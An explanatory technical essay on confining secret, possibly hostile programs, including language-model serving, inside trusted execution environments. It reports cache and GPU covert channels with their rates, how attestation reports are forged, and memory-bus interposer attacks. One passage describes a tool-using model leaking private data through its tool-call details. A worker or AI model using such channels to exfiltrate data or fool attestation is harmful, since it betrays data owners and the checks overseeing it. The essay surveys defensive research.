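Sharing a database between clients was harder in SGX enclaves. Processors reserved only 128 to 256 MB of protected memory for enclaves, and two enclaves could not securely share any of it. A service that gave each client a separate enclave therefore needed a copy of its database in each one. When the copies no longer fitted in protected memory, the machine had to keep encrypting pages and moving them out.

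*CHANCEL* (Ahmad, Kim and colleagues, 2021) puts all the clients into one enclave and gives each client a thread, a separate line of execution within the same program. Each thread has a private block of memory, and all threads can read a common region. The compiler enforces this by adding instructions before memory accesses. For a write, these keep only the last 30 bits of the address, which give a position within a one-gigabyte block, and add them to the starting address of the client's block. The write then lands in that block whatever address the worker computed. Similar instructions limit reads to the private block and the common region. A validator inside the enclave rejects programs that lack these instructions.

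CHANCEL encrypts each thread's output for the client that the thread is serving, sends it in fixed amounts at fixed intervals, and clears the thread's memory before the next client. On a standard set of benchmarks, the added instructions slowed programs by 12.43% on average.

The benefit of sharing varies widely. With four clients and a 112 MB product catalogue, a recommendation took 8.7 milliseconds in CHANCEL and 158 milliseconds with a separate enclave for each client. With a 30 MB drug database, the difference was 2%.

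Deflection addresses a different problem, how a data owner can trust a program whose author keeps the code secret. Attestation normally gives the owner a fingerprint of the program, but this helps only if somebody the owner trusts has inspected the code behind it. *Confidential Attestation* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2020) describes the system under its earlier name, CAT-SGX. The owner attests a small public checker, and the checker examines the secret program inside the enclave.

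One established way to do this is for the code provider to supply a mathematical proof that the program obeys the rules, but such proofs can be 1,000 times larger than the program. Deflection uses a simpler method, in which the code provider's compiler inserts a safeguard before each critical operation, such as writing to memory or calling out of the enclave, and lists every place the program may jump to. The checker then follows every path through the program and rejects it if a safeguard is missing.

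Nobody has to trust the compiler, even though it does more than the checker. The checker is about 2,000 lines of code. With its libraries it comes to 1.9 MB, compared with about 19 MB for the Native Client library in Ryoan, and its smaller size makes it easier for the data owner to inspect. The slowdown averaged about 20% with all the safeguards and about 10% without those against side and covert channels, though other figures in the same paper go up to 35%.

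In one scenario from the paper, a pharmaceutical company sends a secret program to a hospital's server to look for drug trial candidates and receives the result. The safeguards do not limit what the result reveals, so the hospital needs a separate policy for that.

A sandbox's code can also be weaker than its published design. In *Understanding TEE Containers, Easy to Use?* (2021), Liu, Chen and colleagues, who included some of Deflection's designers, examined eight systems for running programs in enclaves. They found that the prototypes of CHANCEL and Deflection lacked several safeguards described in their papers. They could only review Ryoan's public code by hand, because it was incomplete and would not run. These findings concern research code from 2021 and do not show that the designs are unsound. But a data owner needs someone to inspect the sandbox itself, because attestation only confirms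 which sandbox is running, and a sandbox with a missing safeguard can still pass.

### What the worker gives up

A confined worker has no network access, so it cannot look anything up or use another company's service unless that service also runs in the sandbox. It also cannot retain the data it has processed, so a spam filter cannot learn from the mail it reads. The code provider gets no logs showing how the program fails on real data.

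Large databases are a problem because everything must fit in memory. Hunt and colleagues suggest dividing a database among several workers where the task allows it. Every worker would then have to process every query, since sending a query only to the worker with the relevant data would show the host what the query was about.

The code provider also has to set limits before seeing the data. If a report is longer than the formula allows, Ryoan cuts off the end. To avoid this, the provider must allow enough space for the longest possible report, and every shorter report then takes up the same space.

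These sandboxes best suit jobs where the private data arrives in a single request and everything else can be loaded beforehand, such as scanning a file for viruses, translating a letter, scoring a genome or answering a question with a fixed language model. A program that compares each patient with all the previous ones is a poor fit because it has to keep data between requests. If one clinic owns all the records, though, it could send them together as one large input.

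A chatbot is a borderline case. The user's device could store the conversation and send all of it with each new message, so the service needs no memory. But the worker would then receive the same text many times and could leak another part each time.

An assistant that searches the web or books appointments cannot work in complete isolation, because contact with outsiders is part of its job.

### Language models on graphics processors

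Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which Erebor excludes. The main processor has to send the GPU a steady stream of commands, and the software that does this is large and changes quickly. vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, received about 7,500 code changes in a year. PyTorch, a machine-learning library that such programs use, has 2.4 million lines of code.

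Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Here is a GIFT*, let the serving software communicate freely but never give it readable data. Their system, GIFT, works because the serving software can decide where data goes and when the GPU processes it without knowing what the data contains. The user's device converts the prompt into tokens, the units the model works with, and encrypts them before the serving software receives them. A trusted monitor of 5,600 lines holds the users' keys and controls the GPU. It decrypts the prompt on its way to the GPU, runs only GPU programs that it registered in advance, and encrypts each result for its owner before returning it to the serving software.

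Encryption alone would not stop the serving software from mixing up users. The researchers showed this on an older version of vLLM by using a known flaw to make it reuse one user's cached data for everyone. Two test users introduced themselves as Alice and Bob, and both received a reply that greeted Alice.

GIFT prevents this by recording who owns each segment of GPU memory. The researchers analyse every GPU program beforehand to determine how data can move from its inputs to its outputs. The monitor applies the resulting rules as the programs run and blocks any step that would combine two users' private data. The rules resemble Ryoan's labels but apply to segments of memory instead of whole workers, so one GPU can process several users' requests together.

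The basic version of GIFT trusts the operating system. A second version also protects against the host by combining the monitor with confidential computing on the main processor and the GPU. Shi and colleagues measured throughput losses of up to 5% for the basic version and 7% for the second. The loss reached 10.7% with speculative decoding, in which a smaller model drafts text for a larger one to check. Neither version addresses side channels.

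The slowdown from the hardware protection itself may shrink further. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that software and configuration changes remove most of it on a recent generation of GPUs, so protected models run almost as fast as unprotected ones. This protection keeps out the machine's operator, but the serving software inside the protected area can still read the prompts unless a system such as GIFT prevents it.

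*KNOX* (2026) runs a tool-using model and its tools inside a confidential virtual machine and a protected GPU, and ties the steps the model may take to the user's prompt. A sandbox in the kernel also guards against system calls that a tool tries to make on its own. The model can still make the tool calls its task requires. If one reaches an outside service, a hostile worker could hide private data in the details of the request, much as Lampson's program hid data in the bill.

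## Leaks through timing and shared hardware

A worker that cannot make system calls can still leak data through the processor, because its activity can change how fast other programs run there. Ryoan and Erebor do not cover most leaks of this kind. To exploit one, the biotechnology company needs a program on the same machine to receive the data. The company could rent a virtual machine there to run that program, or the cloud provider could run it.

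### How two programs signal through a cache

Programs on the same processor compete for space in its cache of recently used data. The accomplice first fills part of the cache with its own data. The worker then sends a 1 by loading enough data to push the accomplice's data out, or a 0 by leaving it there. The accomplice reads its data again and times the read. A slow read means 1, because the data had to come from main memory.

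Neither program touches the other's memory, so access control has nothing to block. Any component that stores information about recent work to speed up later work can carry a signal in the same way. Examples include the branch predictor, which uses past behaviour to predict which way a program will go at its next branch, and the translation buffer, which stores recently used translations of memory addresses.

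These components hold the signal after the worker has stopped. The worker can also slow the accomplice by flooding the memory bus, which carries data between the processor and main memory, but only while both programs are running.

### Channels that remained in 2016

In *Your Processor Leaks Information*, Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2016) tested whether an operating system could close the channels inside a single processor core. They used six Intel and ARM processors released between 2012 and 2015. A sender and a receiver took turns on the core, each running for one to three milliseconds. They ran on seL4, an operating system mathematically proven to contain no storage channels, so any leak had to come from timing.

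The researchers measured each channel, then applied every countermeasure the processor offered. At each switch between programs, they emptied the caches and the translation buffer. Where the processor allowed it, they also cleared the branch predictor and turned off data prefetching, which loads data before a program requests it. The table gives the average number of bits the receiver could learn per turn on two of the processors.

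| Component | Intel Core i7-6700, before | After | ARM Cortex-A53, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data cache | 3.3 | 0.18 | 2.8 | 0.15 |
| Instruction cache | 0.37 | 0.18 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Translation buffer | 2.5 | 0.11 | 3.4 | 0.14 |
| Branch predictor: past directions | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Branch predictor: past destinations | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.15 |

No channel closed completely on any processor, although some of the leaks are small. Sampling error could account for up to 1.2 of the 1.9 bits in the last row of the Intel column.

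The clearest failure is the Intel processor's record of past branch directions, which no instruction could clear. The sender gets 500 turns a second and can send one bit in each, so the channel carries about 500 bits per second. That is five times the rate the US Department of Defense classed as "high", and enough to leak a 128-bit key in about a quarter of a second. Ge and colleagues used simple encodings and expected further engineering to increase the rate.

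A copy of a component's contents can also remain elsewhere after the component is cleared. When the researchers emptied only the translation buffer on the Intel processor, the leak fell only from 2.5 bits to 2.2, presumably because the data cache holds translations too. They concluded that operating systems cannot close these channels until manufacturers provide ways to clear or divide every component that retains traces of past work.

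### Processor measurements from 2025 and 2026

Those processors are now old, but researchers have kept finding channels in newer designs. *Demoting Security via Exploitation of Cache Demote Operation* (2025) uses a recent Intel instruction that moves data to a more distant cache. Its channel carried 2.9 million bits per second with 0.018% error. *On Abnormal Execution Timing of Conditional Jump Instructions* (2026) reports a channel that carried 16.1 million bits per second with 4.54% error on an Intel processor. The three earlier channels it cites carried at most 1.4 million bits per second.

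Features that improve performance often create new channels. Some caches compress data to hold more of it, and the time needed to decompress it can carry a signal. *Exploiting Decompression Latency for Covert Channels in Inter-Line-Compressed LLCs* (2026) measured 2.9 million bits per second through this channel. The older method of filling the cache and timing a second read reached 220,000 bits per second, and both had error rates just under 1%.

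A defence against timing leaks can itself create a channel for leaking data. *Shield Bash* (2025) reports sending about 6,000 bytes per second, with a 0.3% error rate, through a cache defence meant to hide timing differences. The test ran on an Intel Xeon E5-2699 v3 and emulated part of the defence in software.

### Graphics processors shared between customers

Cloud providers can share a GPU among customers in several ways, and the amount of hardware two customers share strongly affects how fast they can signal to each other.

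NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets programs run on the same GPU cores at the same time. In *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks*, Han and Talbot (2026) used the unit that fetches data for each core as a channel between two such programs. The sender keeps the unit busy or leaves it idle, and the receiver times its own requests to tell which. With a sender and a receiver on every core, the channel carried 20 million bits per second on a V100, 27 million on an A100 and 44 million on an H100. It was faster on the newer GPUs partly because they have more cores.

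Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is a stricter NVIDIA feature that gives each customer a partition with its own cores. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) shows a way to send data between partitions on the GH200, which combines a main processor and a GPU. The GH200 counts how often the GPU reads each region of main memory and moves heavily used pages into the GPU's own memory. All partitions share one set of counters. A sender can signal a receiver by taking over the counter the receiver needs, and the receiver detects that its page has not moved.

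NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider this a security issue. It described the side-channel leakage as coarse-grained and said that untrusted customers do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection between processors. The researchers replied that their attack does not need a shared NVLink connection. Coarse-grained leakage may reveal less to someone eavesdropping on an honest program, but a program that cooperates with the attacker can still transmit exact data.

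When customers share NVLink, the link itself can carry a signal. *NVBleed* (2025) measured such a signal between GPUs assigned to the same virtual machine.

Customers with separate GPUs and no direct link may still share the server's main memory. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) had one GPU write to many pages of main memory while a program on another GPU timed its own reads. The writes slowed the reads enough to carry a message, even between separate containers and user accounts.

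The table compares the four arrangements. The figures in the last column are for an uncompressed genome of six billion bits and exclude the extra bits needed to correct errors.

| What the programs share | Hardware | Bits per second | Error rate | Time to send a genome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU cores | H100 | 44 million | Below 1% | 2 minutes | Han and Talbot |
| A link between GPUs | Google Cloud machine | 70,590 | 4.78% | 1 day | *NVBleed* |
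| A GPU divided by MIG | GH200 | 8,500 | 1.5% | 8 days | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |
| Main memory only | Server with Blackwell GPUs | 20 | 0–2% | 9.5 years | Song and colleagues |

Stronger separation protects the whole genome well, but even the slowest of these channels could send a 128-bit key in under seven seconds.

### Controlling when the result appears

The simplest timing signal is how long the worker takes. Trusted software can hide this by holding every result until a fixed time. If a typical analysis takes ten minutes and the longest takes an hour, every report arrives after an hour, and the software has to stop any job that runs longer.

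Because the report arrives at a fixed time, anyone who sees only its arrival can't tell when the worker finished. The cloud provider, however, can also see when the processor goes idle. Hiding the finish time from the provider would require keeping the processor busy for the full hour, so a typical job would use six times as much processor time.

A less wasteful option is to round the running time up to one of a few permitted values. If these are 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 minutes, any job that needs between 1 and 128 minutes takes at most twice as long as it needs. But a choice among eight values carries three bits per run, so a hostile worker could still send a 128-bit key in 43 runs.

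Neither method affects what an accomplice can observe through the cache or memory while the worker is running.

### Clearing and dividing the hardware

System software can clear the traces one job leaves in the processor before starting the next. How much this slows the machine depends on how selectively the processor can clear them. The Intel processors that Ge and colleagues tested could only empty all their caches at once, which forces the next program to reload its data from main memory. The researchers estimated that emptying only the small caches nearest the core would take microseconds, so doing it up to 1,000 times a second would not appreciably reduce speed.

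Clearing does not cover components that the processor provides no way to clear, and it does not prevent leaks to programs running on other cores at the same time.

Partitioning can help with the second gap. In page colouring, the operating system chooses each job's memory so that different jobs use different parts of a large shared cache. Each job then has less cache, which slows programs that need a lot of it. The method does not work for the small caches and other components inside a core, because the program's own addresses determine which parts it uses.

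Cache partitioning also leaves main memory shared. *RogueRFM* (2025) describes three memory channels that earlier researchers had built:

- One virtual machine can slow another by locking the memory bus.
- A program can detect whether a recent access has left a row of the memory chip open, because reading from an open row is faster.
- Some hosts save space by merging identical pages from different virtual machines, and writing to a merged page takes longer.

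Fixed time slots prevent programs on the same core from competing for the bus at the same moment, but, as on Multics, they leave some time idle. The hardware state also needs to be cleared between slots. In the 2016 experiments, the sender and receiver took turns and still communicated through what each left behind.

MIG partitions a GPU between programs. Han and Talbot note that it blocks a related attack, in which one program makes another run hundreds of times slower, but that it also makes sharing less flexible. MIG should also block their covert channel, which needs both programs on the same cores. It does not block the channel through the GH200's shared counters.

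For main memory, an operator can place customers on separate memory controllers, the circuits that handle access to the memory chips. In Song and colleagues' tests, activity on the same controller added 336 nanoseconds to an 845-nanosecond read, while activity on the other controller added 0.3 nanoseconds. Separating customers this way gives the operator less freedom in placing jobs, and programs may have to use more distant memory. The researchers did not measure either effect.

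They also tested padding, in which a program constantly uses 256 MB of memory so that its activity does not depend on its secrets. This reduced an eavesdropper's accuracy from 96% to 47%, no better than guessing. Padding uses extra memory and bandwidth. It also requires the program's cooperation, so a hostile worker could leave it out.

### Giving a job the whole machine

If the clinic's job has a machine to itself, no other customer can watch its caches, GPUs or memory while it runs, but the clinic also pays for whatever the job leaves unused. One of the servers in Song and colleagues' tests had six GPUs, so the clinic would have to pay for all six on such a server even if its job needed only one.

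Other customers could still see when the machine sends network traffic, and the next customer to use it could find traces of the job unless the provider clears the hardware properly. The provider's hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, also runs on the same processors and can receive leaked data, even when the job runs in a confidential virtual machine.

The provider also controls most of the defences in the last two sections, because clearing, partitioning and time slots usually depend on the operating system or hypervisor. A colluding provider could skip the clearing or place the accomplice in the worker's partition. Remote attestation would not reveal this, because the hypervisor is outside the protected area.

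### Programs whose timing does not depend on the data

Another approach is to stop private data from affecting the worker's timing at all. *Making Your Program Oblivious* (Alam and Chen, 2023) compares ways to write programs whose steps and memory accesses are the same for every input. Such a program runs both branches of a conditional and keeps the result it needs. To look up one entry in a table, it reads every entry or uses oblivious RAM.

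This prevents an observer from learning the data through the cache, but running every branch often takes much more computation. Programmers have to find each step that depends on private data, and the compilers that automate this work are mostly experimental. A hostile author has no reason to take these precautions, so the clinic needs a way to enforce them.

*BliMe* (ElAtali, Gunn and colleagues, 2022) describes a processor design and assumes that an attacker controls all the software on the server, including the operating system. The client first attests a separate security chip and agrees on a key with it. The server then passes the client's encrypted data to a hardware engine, which decrypts the data and marks it as secret in a single step.

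The processor attaches a tag to each marked value in its registers, caches and memory. Anything calculated from marked data is marked too. The worker can add and multiply marked values freely, but the processor stops it with a fault if it tries to:

- use a marked value to decide which instruction comes next;
- use a marked value as a memory address;
- use a marked value in an instruction whose duration depends on that value;
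- combine marked data from different clients.

Marked results can leave only through the hardware engine, which encrypts them with the key of the client whose data they came from. The software has no instruction for simply removing a mark.

Under BliMe, the worker can't use faults to leak a patient's data the way it can use forbidden calls under Erebor. To cause a fault for some patients and not others, it would have to branch on the patient's data, and the branch itself causes a fault for every patient.

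This comes close to noninterference. ElAtali and colleagues wrote a computer-checked proof that if two machine states differ only in their marked values, they still differ only in marked values after the next instruction. The proof covers a simplified processor with eight instructions, not the full design. BliMe is not designed to stop attacks by someone with physical access to the server.

On a prototype based on an open-source processor, BliMe slowed standard benchmarks by 23% on average. In simulation, the slowdown was 25%, and fetching the tags more efficiently reduced it to 8%. The prototype used up to 1.4% more power and 9% more circuitry.

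These figures cover the overhead of handling tags but not the work of rewriting programs. Programs that process no marked data run unchanged, and so does a standard matrix multiplication. A simple search for the largest number in a list causes a fault because it branches on each comparison. The programmer has to replace the branch with arithmetic that gives the same answer.

A language model would need similar changes. It normally uses each token of the prompt to look up an entry in a table, which would mean using marked data as an address. It also stops when it has finished its answer, so under BliMe it would have to run for a number of steps that does not depend on the prompt.

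BliMe suits a clinic that wants its own report back. Researchers would have to modify it to combine records from several clinics or to publish a result that anyone can read.

### KingsGuard and leaks from enclaves

KingsGuard also marks secret data in hardware, but it aims to protect honest programs that contain mistakes. Allaqband, Deepanjali S and colleagues (2026), in *KingsGuard*, designed it to keep data inside an enclave even if an attacker exploits a bug in the enclave's code. It makes three checks:

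- If the program tries to store a marked value outside the enclave, the hardware writes zeros instead, unless the program has followed an approved release path.
- If a marked value has influenced an address outside the enclave, the hardware substitutes a fixed address. Otherwise an attacker could learn the secret from which page the program accessed.
- If the program writes to a register that other software can read, the hardware labels the register with the enclave's identity and prevents anyone else from reading the value.

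The release paths let the program return results. The developer lists the sequences of branches that lead to a legitimate release, and the program file includes a fingerprint of each sequence. As the program runs, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the branches the program has taken and permits the release only if this fingerprint matches one in the file. An attacker who diverts the program to a different path gets zeros.

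KingsGuard slowed programs by 5.69% on average and needed 10.8% more circuitry. Before a program can use KingsGuard's protection, its developer must mark the sensitive data and list the release paths, but no other source-code changes are needed.

That makes KingsGuard a poor defence against a hostile code provider, who could leave the clinic's records unmarked or approve a path that leaks them. Allaqband and colleagues list rules for tracking data through calculations, loads and stores, but none for values set after a branch on marked data. The earlier program that sets *public* to 1 if the patient is a carrier would apparently get past KingsGuard, whereas BliMe would stop it at the branch.

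KingsGuard does not address timing channels. The researchers combined it with an existing cache design that makes it harder for programs to find and fill the same part of the cache. This added 1.93% to the running time.

### Why many designs exclude these channels

Designers have practical reasons to leave timing and shared hardware out of their guarantees. Software cannot clear a hardware component unless the processor provides a way to. Alam and Chen leave cache attacks to manufacturers because these attacks affect all processors, with or without enclaves. Allaqband and colleagues expect operators to add existing timing defences to their design. Han and Talbot point out that people can judge a defence only against known channels. They found the channels they report by measuring parts of the GPU that nobody had fully examined.

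The exclusion is easier to accept when the worker is honest. Song and colleagues tried to infer the length of a language model's answers from another GPU. Their estimates were very accurate when they could tell where each request began and ended, but with the larger models they could do so in only six of nine attempts. They learned nothing from a standard vLLM set-up in four configurations. This may have been because it wrote to main memory in short bursts, but a hostile worker could write steadily instead.

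Han and Talbot's results on the H100 show that data can leak much faster when the sending program cooperates. They had to time one million encryptions to recover a 128-bit key from a program that was not trying to leak it. A program that deliberately used the same part of the GPU to send data could transmit over 300,000 such keys per second.

A sandbox that does not guard against these channels can therefore confine a hostile worker only if no accomplice can observe the hardware the worker uses. Even if the clinic rents a whole machine, it has to trust the cloud provider not to help the biotechnology company.

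## Certifying the host: attestation and accreditation

A sandbox such as Ryoan protects the clinic only if the cloud provider really runs it, on hardware that works as its manufacturer promises. The clinic can get evidence of this from remote attestation, which provides a signature from the hardware, and from accreditation, which provides the judgement of an institution that has inspected the host.

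### Remote attestation on an Intel server

Ryoan, CHANCEL and Deflection run in Intel's SGX enclaves, which Intel plans to phase out after its Diamond Rapids server processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Their replacement is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), which protects whole virtual machines. The hypervisor still starts and schedules these machines, but Intel-signed software called the TDX module controls their protected memory.

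Suppose the biotechnology company's service runs in such a machine. Attestation then goes as follows:

1. As the hypervisor loads the virtual machine's first pages of memory, the TDX module computes a hash of them. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. The module stores this launch measurement where the hypervisor should be unable to alter it.
2. The virtual machine's firmware measures the operating system before starting it, and the operating system can measure the programs it loads in turn.
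3. The clinic sends a fresh random number. The virtual machine creates a pair of encryption keys and requests a report from the TDX module. The report contains the measurements and a hash of the random number and the public key.
4. An Intel enclave on the same server confirms that the report came from this processor and signs it. A chain of certificates links the signing key to Intel.
5. The clinic checks the certificates and the signature. It also checks that the firmware is up to date, that debug mode is off, and that the measurements match the software it expects.
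6. The clinic uses the public key from the report to agree on an encryption key with the virtual machine, and only then sends the records.

In step 2, each new measurement goes into a register by the rule

new value = H(old value, H(component)),

where H is the hash function. Because nobody can feasibly run H backwards, software that loads later can add to the record but can't erase an earlier entry. The random number prevents the host from replaying an old report, and the public key ties the report to the machine at the other end of the connection.

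The firmware check matters because the TDX module can have flaws. In August 2026, Intel released updates for several flaws, which it rated as high severity (Intel, 2026). The rest of the procedure does little to protect a clinic that still accepts the older version.

A GPU needs its own report because the TDX module doesn't measure the GPU's firmware. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs can sign a report of their firmware and settings. Software in the virtual machine checks this report and sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU. The clinic can ask to see both reports, but it relies on the virtual machine to confirm that the GPU that signed the report is the one doing the work. The clinic can't trust that confirmation if an attacker can forge TDX reports. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) learned to forge them, then presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer and ran a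 language model service with no hardware protection.

### What a valid report proves

If the hardware is sound, a valid report proves that a genuine TDX machine loaded software with a certain fingerprint and supplied the public key. The fingerprint doesn't show what the software does, so a program that copies genomes into its output can also get a valid report.

The measurements also describe the software only as it was when it loaded, so they stay the same if an attacker later exploits a bug to take over the program. Allaqband and colleagues list a dozen attacks and flaws of the kind KingsGuard addresses, most of them bugs in protected code. One attack extracted complete dumps of an enclave's memory.

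An attestation report also does not show where the machine is. Sakurai (2026) points out in *TEE Anchor* that a server in an attacker's office can produce the same evidence as one in a guarded data centre.

### From a fingerprint to code the clinic can trust

The most direct approach is for the clinic to hire an auditor, who reads the source code, compiles it, and compares the resulting fingerprint with the one in the report. This works only if the same source always compiles to the same bytes. The auditor also has to repeat the work for every update, which is hard for software that changes as often as vLLM. The auditor might still miss a carefully hidden covert channel, and the biotechnology company may refuse to show its source to anyone.

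A public log requires less of the clinic. The company publishes the fingerprint of every release, ideally with the program itself, in a record whose entries can't be changed or removed. The clinic's software refuses to connect to a server whose fingerprint is missing from the log. The company then cannot give this one clinic a special version without leaving evidence.

Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until a single hash covers the whole log. To prove that a release is among a million entries, the operator has to supply only about 20 hashes, one for each level of the tree. The operator could still show different logs to different customers, so independent parties need to compare the top hashes they receive. A leak in a published release also remains until somebody looks for and finds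 it.

The third approach is to attest a trusted sandbox that holds the secret program, as Ryoan, Erebor and Deflection do. The auditor then reads a few thousand lines of public code, and the company can change its own program every day without another audit. But the clinic depends on the sandbox to block every channel, including the timing and hardware channels that these systems largely leave open.

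The sandbox suits this clinic best because the company wants to keep its program secret. A log would still help many data owners share the work of inspecting each sandbox release. All three approaches assume that the report is genuine.

### Devices on the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers did not have this weakness. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel gave up the stronger protection to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

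Two of the attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, only listen. TEE.fail recovered an Intel attestation key while the processor made a single signature. The signature depends on a secret random number, k, which the processor handles a few bits at a time, using each group of bits to pick an entry from a table. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of every entry as the processor filled the table. They then watched which ciphertexts it read back, and each match revealed a few more bits of k. Given k, anyone can compute the private key d from the signature (r, s) and the hash h of the signed message:

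d = (s × k − h) / r, modulo a fixed public number.

With this key, the researchers could sign reports for any computer. Their server had Intel's "UpToDate" status, so it would have passed the clinic's checks. The attack also needs a modified operating system to place the right data on the monitored memory module and control the enclave's pace.

The third attack, Battering RAM, changes the traffic. Its device behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, according to its designers (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, put the device's cost at less than 50 euros. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) gives a range of $50 to $1,000 for the devices in Battering RAM and WireTap.

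Battering RAM works only with DDR4, an older type of memory. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a different way to tamper with the newer DDR5. A device discards selected writes, so the old contents stay in memory. They still decrypt correctly, and the processor cannot detect that they are out of date.

On TDX, the researchers used this to attack the tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach. The TDX module fills a new table with empty entries before use. When the device discards those writes, the table keeps entries the attacker prepared earlier, which let the attacker's virtual machine reach any physical address. In the default memory mode, the researchers switched another customer's machine into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form, and restored the original data so that the customer noticed nothing. Each attempt to set the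 debug flag had a 50% chance of success.

TDX has a stricter memory mode that blocks this theft, but a variant of the attack still works in that mode. The attacker starts a backdoored virtual machine and overwrites its launch measurement with that of a trusted program. The TDX module then issues a valid report containing the false measurement. A company that colludes with the host could show the clinic Ryoan's measurement while running a different program.

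### Attacks that need no device

A host can also attack some AMD servers through software alone. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP, and a small security processor inside the main chip signs its reports. To stop anyone from passing off old, flawed firmware as new, AMD derives the signing key from a secret seed and the firmware's version number. In outline, the chip hashes the seed 255 − v times for version v, so version 10 receives the seed after 245 hashes and version 11 after 244. The newer firmware can compute the older key by hashing once more, but the older firmware can't reverse a hash to compute the newer key.

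This protection depends on keeping the original seed secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from EPYC Milan, the first processor generation with SEV-SNP. They ran their own code on the security processor by exploiting a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 without technical details. They then found that AMD had protected the chip's fuses, which hold permanent secrets, against reading but not properly against writing. With the seed, an attacker can forge a report for any firmware version, so installing an update does not help.

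XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another attack. When the server starts, the security processor sets up a table of which virtual machine owns each page of memory. Mior reroutes the security processor's reads and writes inside the chip, sending them to a device the attacker controls instead of to memory. The start-up checks pass, but the real table is never set up. The hypervisor can then read and change protected memory or forge reports. In a third attack, *SKYFALL*, privileged software recovers a confidential virtual machine's data from what remains in the processor's cache.

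| Attack | What the attacker needs besides control of the host's software | Products | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | $50 device | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Access to protected memory, including SGX attestation keys |
| WireTap (2025) | Device costing up to $1,000 | Intel SGX with DDR4 | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Equipment costing under $1,000 | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Forged Intel reports; signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
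| DDRop (2026) | $159 device | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | On TDX, a customer's memory and a forged measurement |
| Seed extraction (2026) | Nothing | AMD EPYC Milan | Ability to forge reports for any firmware version |
| Mior (2026) | Nothing | AMD SEV-SNP | Protected memory and forged reports |
| Skyfall (2026) | Nothing | AMD SEV-SNP | Data from confidential virtual machines |

### When the host owns the machine

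The manufacturers treat the software attacks as flaws to fix. AMD issued a security notice about the first step of the seed extraction and assigned Skyfall an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. But Intel (2025) called the interposer attacks WireTap and Battering RAM outside the scope of its memory encryption and said that it would not register them as vulnerabilities. A later notice, Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), takes the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update.

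This is a reasonable limit if the clinic mainly worries about remote intruders or other customers, because a locked data centre keeps both away from the memory slots. But it is a poor limit if the clinic distrusts the cloud provider, which has physical access to the machines and controls the system software. An interposer attack requires only those two things. De Meulemeester and colleagues say their device takes minutes to install and runs at full memory speed. They list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and legal compulsion among the ways an attacker could get access.

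At a large cloud provider, a dishonest technician would probably need help from someone who controls the hypervisor, and the company would risk its business by joining in. A smaller host, such as a biotechnology company that runs the service on its own servers, faces neither obstacle.

Chuang and colleagues found many services that use these processors so that customers don't have to trust the operator. One was Secret, a blockchain network whose nodes all share a master key. The researchers extracted one node's private key, which gave them the master key and the whole network's confidential data. A clinic should therefore ask whether a service shares keys between hosts, since one dishonest host could expose every customer's data.

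One response is to prove who manages a machine. In Sakurai's design, TEE Anchor, an organisation reads the permanent identifier of each of its processors and signs a certificate for it. The clinic performs ordinary attestation, then checks that the identifier of the processor that produced the report appears in the organisation's certificate. An attacker who steals an attestation key from a server at home can't use it to impersonate a server in the data centre, because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to one processor. On TDX, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

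Intel and AMD offer similar endorsements, but Intel's covers only its own processors and AMD's is mainly for cloud providers. The Proof of Cloud Alliance keeps a shared register of processors and their locations, and its members may have to see a machine in person before voting to add it.

These schemes protect the clinic from outsiders who pretend to be the cloud provider. But if the provider fits an interposer to its own server, its certificate remains valid. The clinic learns which organisation controls the hardware, but still has to decide whether to trust that organisation.

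### AI services that rely on attestation

Several large companies now use attestation to persuade users that company staff can't read what they send to AI models. Apple launched Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests that are too demanding for the models on a phone or laptop. The user's device encrypts each request for particular servers, and accepts a server only if the server's attested software appears in a public log. Apple publishes the software images for outsiders to inspect, provides tools for running them on a Mac, and offers up to $1 million for reports of the most serious flaws. The servers are supposed to delete a request's data after answering it, and they have no general way for staff to log in. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next Apple models would build on Google's Gemini, and that Apple's AI features would still run on Apple devices and Private Cloud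 Compute.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes trusted execution environments as separating whoever runs the chip, whoever secures it, and whoever controls the data. Apple both runs and secures the chip, and it also writes the software, so a signature from its hardware is Apple vouching for itself. Apple tries to make up for this by imaging the servers' components during manufacture and checking them again on arrival, while an outside observer monitors the process. These inspections address interposers more directly than anything Intel or AMD promises, but users have to trust them.

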